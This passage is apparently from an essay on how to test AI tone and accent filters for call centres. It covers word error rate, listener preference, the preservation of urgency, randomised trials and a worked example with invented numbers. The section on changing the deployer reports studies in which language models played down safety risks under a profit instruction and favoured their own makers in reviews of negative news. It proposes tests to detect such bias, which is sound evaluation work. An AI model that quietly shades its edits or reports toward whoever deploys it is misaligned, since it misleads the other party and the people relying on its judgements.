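This measure counts a lost "not" the same as a lost "the". A tone filter that doesn't change the words can get an error score close to zero no matter how much urgency it removes.

A closer accent match can also make words harder to recognise. *AccentCanvas* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter for dubbing films that can add a foreign accent to native English as well as remove one. When it added an accent, listeners rated the match at 3.44 out of 5, against 3.09 and 2.51 for two rival systems. But a speech recogniser got 17.1% of the words in the converted speech wrong, against 6.5% and 5.8% for the rivals.

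Call centres convert in the other direction, where the trade-off is less consistent. AccentCanvas had a word error rate of 16.9%. Two rivals sounded less American, but one made more errors and the other made fewer (10.9%). Choosing by word error rate alone would favour a system that works from a transcript, which had the lowest rate (3.2%) but sounded the least natural, with a listener rating of 1.58 out of 5.

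The problem with naturalness scores is that sounding human is different from being pleasant to talk to. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had six commercial text-to-speech systems speak 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer service workers. Listeners heard what the customer had just said, then two versions of the reply. Half the listeners picked which version sounded more like a real person, and the other half picked which one they would rather talk to.

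Listeners chose the synthetic voices over the actors' own recordings 19% of the time when judging which sounded more human, but 36% of the time when deciding whom to talk to. For the second choice, they picked the most popular system over the actors 49% of the time. The ranking of the systems also changed. Listeners picked Rime's voices over an average system's 68% of the time for sounding human, but only 49% of the time for conversation, while Google's rose from 33% to 49%.

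Automatic naturalness scores did worse than either question. On all three that Girard and colleagues tried, the human actors scored below every synthetic system. A vendor that tuned its filter to raise such a score could easily make the output sound less human.

Even a good measure of preference covers only the listener. A customer might love a converted voice that the worker wouldn't recognise as her own. *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for cloned voices of 40 Mandarin speakers. Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for speakers with heavy regional accents, but thought the accented speakers' clones sounded less like the people they came from. Automatic measures of voice similarity didn't detect this difference once the researchers allowed for how much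 each speaker's own recordings varied. A vendor could therefore cite a similarity score as evidence that its software preserves a worker's voice, even when people who know her disagree.

### A mediator that both sides can see

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports the result for each side separately, and filter trials should do the same. Hale and Gratch asked 164 Americans to play an online seller whose customer believes he has received the wrong basketball jersey. The seller and customer have already posted bad reviews of each other, and they argue by text about a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

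Before the chat, each seller divided 100 points among these issues. A seller who gave 40 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed would score 70 for a deal that achieved both and nothing else. If either side walked away, both scored zero. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, novice human mediators recruited online joined 50, and 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator knew what each side wanted and could step in after any message.

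The negativity of the sellers' messages, scored by another AI model on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator spoke. The human mediators had no significant effect. Disputes ended in a walk-out 47% of the time with the AI, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

For the points, Hale and Gratch compared only the AI and human mediators. The two sides have more to trade when one cares mostly about the refund and the other mostly about the reviews, so they tested whether the AI's advantage grew as the sides' priorities differed more. In the results, β measures how fast the advantage grew, in standard deviations.

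| Whose points | β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Buyer | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Both together | 0.37 | 0.056 |

The separate rows suggest that the AI probably helped sellers but leave it uncertain whether it helped buyers. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it probably helped both. The separate rows don't show that buyers lost, or even that sellers gained more than buyers, since the two estimates are close. The buyer's row is also weak evidence about people, because the language model GPT-4o played every buyer. A filter trial would need real people on both sides. If softening lowered callers' scores by 5 points and raised workers' scores by 15, the joint score would rise by 10 and the filter would appear to have helped everybody.

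The mediator also differs from a filter in that it speaks in its own name. Both sides can ignore its suggestion, and their own messages arrive as they wrote them. In one dispute handled by a human mediator, a seller who had been willing to give a refund lost patience and wrote "I don't negotiate with customers like this". The buyer then walked away. A filter might have softened that sentence, and the buyer would have kept bargaining with someone who had given up.

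When a seller writes more calmly after a mediator's message, the seller's behaviour has changed, but a filter can make a caller sound calmer while he is as furious as ever. SoftVoice's anger index measures what the worker hears, so a trial would also have to measure the caller's voice before the software changes it.

### Do meaning, emotion and urgency get through?

The first tests can use recordings, so that mistakes don't hurt anyone. *Ouvia* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for testing whether meaning gets through. An English speaker reads out a message of 40 to 60 words, such as a request to a pharmacist, and software translates it into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answers up to ten questions about it, and a bilingual checker marks the answers. The English speaker rates the translation twice, before and after seeing the marks.

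Ratings fell once people saw the marks, from an average of 3.76 to 3.35 out of 5 among Hindi speakers using English. The share of correct answers also predicted the final ratings better than the checker's overall quality score did, although the speakers had seen both. An accent or tone filter could be tested the same way, without the bilingual checker. Half the listeners would hear the original and half the filtered version, and all would answer questions about important details, such as which medicine the caller takes and what will happen tonight.

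To test emotion, different people should judge the original and the filtered version, so that nobody remembers the other one. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) uses this design to find out what hesitations convey. Some people hear a recording, some read a transcript with the hesitations left in, and some read a cleaned-up transcript. Each person lists up to five emotions and rates their strength. For translated speech, *STEB* (2026) includes a scale from 1, for an opposite or unrelated emotion, to 5, for the same emotion with the same intensity and attitude. Its instructions sensibly warn against giving credit just because the topic implies an emotion, since a sentence about a broken oxygen machine can sound frightening even in writing. *StressTransfer* (2025) has 218 English sentences with Chinese translations for testing whether emphasis survives.

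Chat rewriters need a similar test. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers rated how well they felt they understood the writer of an emotional post. A chain of about a hundred AI rewrites lowered the rating from 5.14 to 4.57 out of 7. A single rewrite should do much less damage, but it could be tested by asking readers the same question.

Testing whether a filter preserves urgency requires measuring what listeners do. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents 183 scenarios for testing voice AI. In nearly all of them, the words stay the same and only the sound changes, which changes the right response. In one, a caller asks for an inhaler refill while gasping for breath. About 20 volunteers also tried the scenarios. They took the routine action on 18% of calls that needed something more protective, and were too cautious on 21% of ordinary ones. A company could run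 the recordings through its filter and see whether its workers' choices change. Most of the voices are synthetic, so the company should also test real calls, with the callers' permission.

Transcripts can't replace recordings in this test. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) describes a clinical call in which a patient answers "No." twice, eighteen turns apart, and listeners judged only the second frustrated. But *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls from Caribbean speakers, notes that medical professionals and repeat callers may report something critical in a level voice. A filter can't remove distress that was never audible, so testing it only on calm emergencies would make it look harmless, while testing it only on screaming callers would exaggerate the danger. The mix of test calls should match the company's real calls.

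### Changing only the deployer

If a filter is supposed to serve both the caller and the worker, its edits shouldn't depend on who pays for it. This is easy to check when the filter runs on a language model. A tester tells the filter that it works for the company and gives it several hundred complaints to edit, then repeats the test naming a consumer association and then the workers' union as its employer, with all other instructions unchanged. If "I want my money back today" becomes "I'd appreciate a refund when convenient" only when the company is the named employer, the filter is favouring the company without being told to.

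*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this. Eight language models reviewed documents from an imaginary manufacturer, each containing an ambiguous safety problem, such as accidents that had doubled every quarter. Each model reviewed them with and without a paragraph telling it to maximise profit. The paragraph also warned against raising false alarms and against missing serious risks. With the paragraph, the models rated the same problems as less severe, and the share of reviews that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Three of the eight models became barely more willing to dismiss the risks, so a company can't assume either way about whether its own model has this fault.

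Naming a deployer probably influences a model less than ordering it to maximise profit, so the effect on a filter might be small. The filter could also favour the company that made its model. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories and found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. It found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. Nobody would notice this bias in a few conversations, nor would they notice a filter slightly softening complaints about its vendor.

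Large tests need a control, because language models also react to changes that shouldn't matter. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the gender of patients in medical questions, a model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they merely reworded a sentence, it changed 14.1%. So the tester should also describe the same deployer in two different ways:

deployer effect = share of edits that change when the deployer changes − share that change when only the wording does

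The tester would then have to read the edits that changed, to see whom they favour.

This test won't work on an accent converter that processes only sound, because it has no instructions to read. The deployer influences it through its settings instead. A tester could compare the settings a vendor recommends to call centres with those it recommends to people who buy the software for their own calls.

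The benchmark in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* includes 75 items in which an AI has to protect its principal's secrets and bargaining position without refusing the principal's reasonable requests. An AI could score well while misleading the other person in the conversation, so a test for filters would also need to score how the filter treats that person.

### A trial with separate results

If a filter passes these tests, the company can try it on real calls. Stress builds up over a shift, so it makes more sense to switch the filter on or off for a worker's whole day than for single calls. The company should choose the days at random. Callers don't know which days are filtered, so the two groups of callers should be similar. A third group of days could have longer breaks and no filter, to check whether the software is better than a simpler remedy. The smile experiment had no unaltered dates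 for comparison, and a company that filtered every call would have no unaltered calls for comparison either.

| Person | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Caller | Whether the problem was fixed, how often he had to ring again, and whether the worker recognised an emergency |
| Worker | Exhaustion at the end of the shift, sick days, and how much abuse she heard |

The company can measure its own costs too, as long as it keeps them separate from each person's result. On days with the filter, a second worker should listen to the original sound and step in when the first one misses something serious, so that the company can count the mistakes without leaving anyone in danger.

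The results also need to be broken down by accent and language. In the *Ouvia* experiment, 66% of White American speakers found the translation usable, compared with 49% of Black American speakers and 43% of Hindi speakers. An overall figure of about half would hide these differences. The gap between White Americans and Hindi speakers was clearest among women, so testing accent and gender separately could miss it. The company should also check how often a tone filter softens the speech of people who aren't angry, since it may mistake ordinary intonation in one language for irritation in another.

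A test needs many speakers from each group. Girard and colleagues found that voices within one company's system differed from each other about three-quarters as much as the systems did. A buyer who sees a demonstration with one worker from Manila therefore learns little about how the filter will perform for the next worker.

### Do people understand the notice?

The simplest test is to play the notice and then ask people what the worker will hear differently, whether the software changes any words, who chose to use it, and what they should do if their problem is urgent. Someone could answer all these questions correctly and still forget the answers once the call starts. So the company should also ask volunteers to play the daughter whose father's spare cylinder runs out tonight, and compare how many mention the cylinder with and without the notice.

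The notice may also harm the person whose words or voice the software changes. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), earlier studies found that people see the sender of a thank-you or an apology as less warm when the message is labeled as written with AI help. A trial of an accent notice should therefore check whether customers treat the worker worse after hearing it. If they do, the company could try different wording before dropping the notice.

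### A thousand calls

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company takes 1,000 calls without a filter and 1,000 similar calls with a softening filter. In each group, 100 callers have a problem that the worker should pass to someone more senior. Workers spot 80 of these problems without the filter and 60 with it, and their stress is a quarter lower when the filter is on.

Missed cases have doubled, from 20 to 40, but the results of a satisfaction survey could still improve. Callers whose urgent problem goes unnoticed might give the lowest mark, but the 900 ordinary callers might be slightly happier because the workers are more relaxed, and there are far more of them.

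| Callers | Score without filter (out of 5) | Score with softening (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with ordinary problems | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Urgent, and the worker noticed | 4 (80 callers) | 4 (60 callers) |
| Urgent, and the worker didn't notice | 1 (20 callers) | 1 (40 callers) |
| Average of all 1,000 | 3.94 | 3.97 |

The average rises even though 20 more people didn't get the help they needed. If the survey arrives before those callers realise something has gone wrong, they might give a 4 like everybody else, and the averages would be 4.00 and 4.09, which would make the filter look even better.

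The company also needs to know about false alarms. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), ten listeners labelled 56% of frustrated voices as frustrated, but also 25% of neutral ones. Suppose the company's workers wrongly escalate 180 of the 900 ordinary calls without the filter, and 90 with it. They handle 800 calls correctly without the filter (80 urgent and 720 ordinary) and 870 with it (60 urgent and 810 ordinary). Accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, although workers again miss twice as many urgent calls. But some of the 60 urgent callers whose calls are still escalated could be better off with the filter, if 90 fewer needless visits mean that an engineer reaches them hours earlier.

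The results also depend partly on chance. With 100 urgent calls in each group, a drop from 80 to 60 is compatible with a true fall of about 8 to 32 percentage points. Showing that a filter is nearly harmless takes far more data. Even if the filter makes no difference, the company would need about 1,000 urgent calls in each group, or 10,000 calls in total per group, to have a good chance of ruling out a fall of more than 5 points.

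It would also have to find out what happened to the extra 20 callers. Some may have called back within the hour and got help, and others may have gone to hospital. The one-quarter drop in workers' stress needs the same follow-up, because it could mean a slightly better mood on a questionnaire or far fewer workers off sick. If lower stress keeps experienced workers from resigning, they might spot more urgent cases next year than their replacements would have.

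The filter may well be worth having at a clothing shop, where a missed case means a manager rings back a day late. For the oxygen supplier, 20 more missed cases in 1,000 calls would be far too many, so it should try something else first. It could show the worker how much the filter is changing the voice. If that brought the number of cases spotted back to 79 and stress still fell by a fifth, this version would be worth testing on more calls.
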